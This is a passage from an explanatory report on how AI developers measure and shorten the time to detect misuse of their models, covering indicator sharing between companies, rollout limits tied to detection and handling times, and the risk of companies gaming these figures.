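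Staff can easily improve these figures dishonestly by closing flags without reading them properly, or by merging an old flag into a new case so that the delay is counted from the later date. A second reviewer could guard against this by rereading a random sample of dismissed flags, but that leaves less time to review the flags still waiting.

### Sharing between developers

When one developer catches an attacker, it can send other developers indicators such as an email address, a payment detail or the distinctive wording of a request. This shortens their detection delay.

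If attackers split the 10 harmful events a day that the model assumes equally between two developers, each developer takes an average of 22 days to catch its first one. The faster developer takes about 11 days on average and the slower about 33. If the first shares what it finds immediately, both can start looking for related attacks around day 11. Sharing helps most when the same people or methods appear at both companies, and doesn't help if the attacks have nothing in common.

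Developers share some information with each other. For example, a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to an influence campaign in Kenya. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more formal arrangement for warnings about what new models can do. A central coordinator in the US government would receive reports from developers and outside researchers and pass the important ones to agencies and companies that could respond, before the information became public. The proposal covers dangerous abilities rather than individual attackers, but a coordinator could handle indicators of misuse similarly.

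O'Brien and colleagues expect that, if the rules are unclear, companies that fear punishment for staying silent may report too much and overwhelm the coordinator, while companies unsure of their legal protection may report too little. Sharing details about people also risks spreading mistakes. If one developer wrongly bans someone and the others copy the ban, that person could lose access to most leading models without knowing why. A company that receives an indicator should therefore treat it as a reason to look at the account, and ban the account only for something the company can confirm itself.

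### Tying a rollout to detection and handling times

A developer could use these measurements to decide how quickly to release a product. Let λ be the number of harmful events a day, D the number of days staff need to confirm and stop a new kind of harm, and B the largest number of events the developer is prepared to let through first. The expected total is 1/p + λD, so the rollout should be small enough that

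λ ≤ (B − 1/p) / D

If B is 500 and the model's other numbers stay the same, the limit is about 28 harmful events a day. If one conversation in a million is harmful, that allows 28 million conversations a day. Cutting the handling time from 14 days to 3 raises the limit to about 130 million conversations, which would give the developer a commercial reason to investigate faster. But if B is less than 111, no rollout is small enough, and the developer first has to improve its chance of catching each event. For help with a biological weapon, where even one success could be disastrous, the developer should rely on preventing the harm.

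In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, the developer estimates how much risk could build up over at least a month if its safeguards suddenly stopped working. It argues that the risk stays acceptable if it corrects the deployment within a month. That argument fails if investigations usually take six weeks, even if the safeguards performed well in tests.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments and expanded its monitoring. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that smaller training runs had resumed while the largest planned run stayed on hold. This shows that a leading developer will sometimes delay training to improve its monitoring. However, the pause affected training rather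 than the number of customers, and OpenAI did not tie the length of the pause to a measured detection or handling time.

Waiting has drawbacks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that tighter controls may require computing power and slow training. Delaying a product also withholds its benefits from people who would have used it safely, and some will go to a competitor with weaker monitoring. A limit on every minor update would be hard to justify. Limits make more sense for new abilities that could cause serious harm and where the developer has little experience of what goes wrong, such as letting an agent send messages or submit forms for millions of people.

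A small release also produces few harms to learn from. At one harmful event a day, the first catch in the model would take an average of 111 days, so a month without a catch would be little evidence that the product was safe. The developer would have to measure how quickly it detects harm by planting test cases instead of waiting for real ones. Not every alarm should stop a release automatically. In the forecasting study where the detectors never stopped raising alarms, the response to the alarms caused the damage. Holding the number of users steady while staff check an alarm is less disruptive than withdrawing the product, and still prevents the problem from growing.

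The harder objection to answer is that companies could game the measurements, since a company that wants to expand would gain from making both times look short. It could plant easy cases, define harm narrowly or close difficult flags early. Outside testers could instead choose and plant the cases without warning, then compare the times they recorded with those the company reported. The external auditors that companies agreed to hire by the end of 2026 could do this if their contracts allow it.
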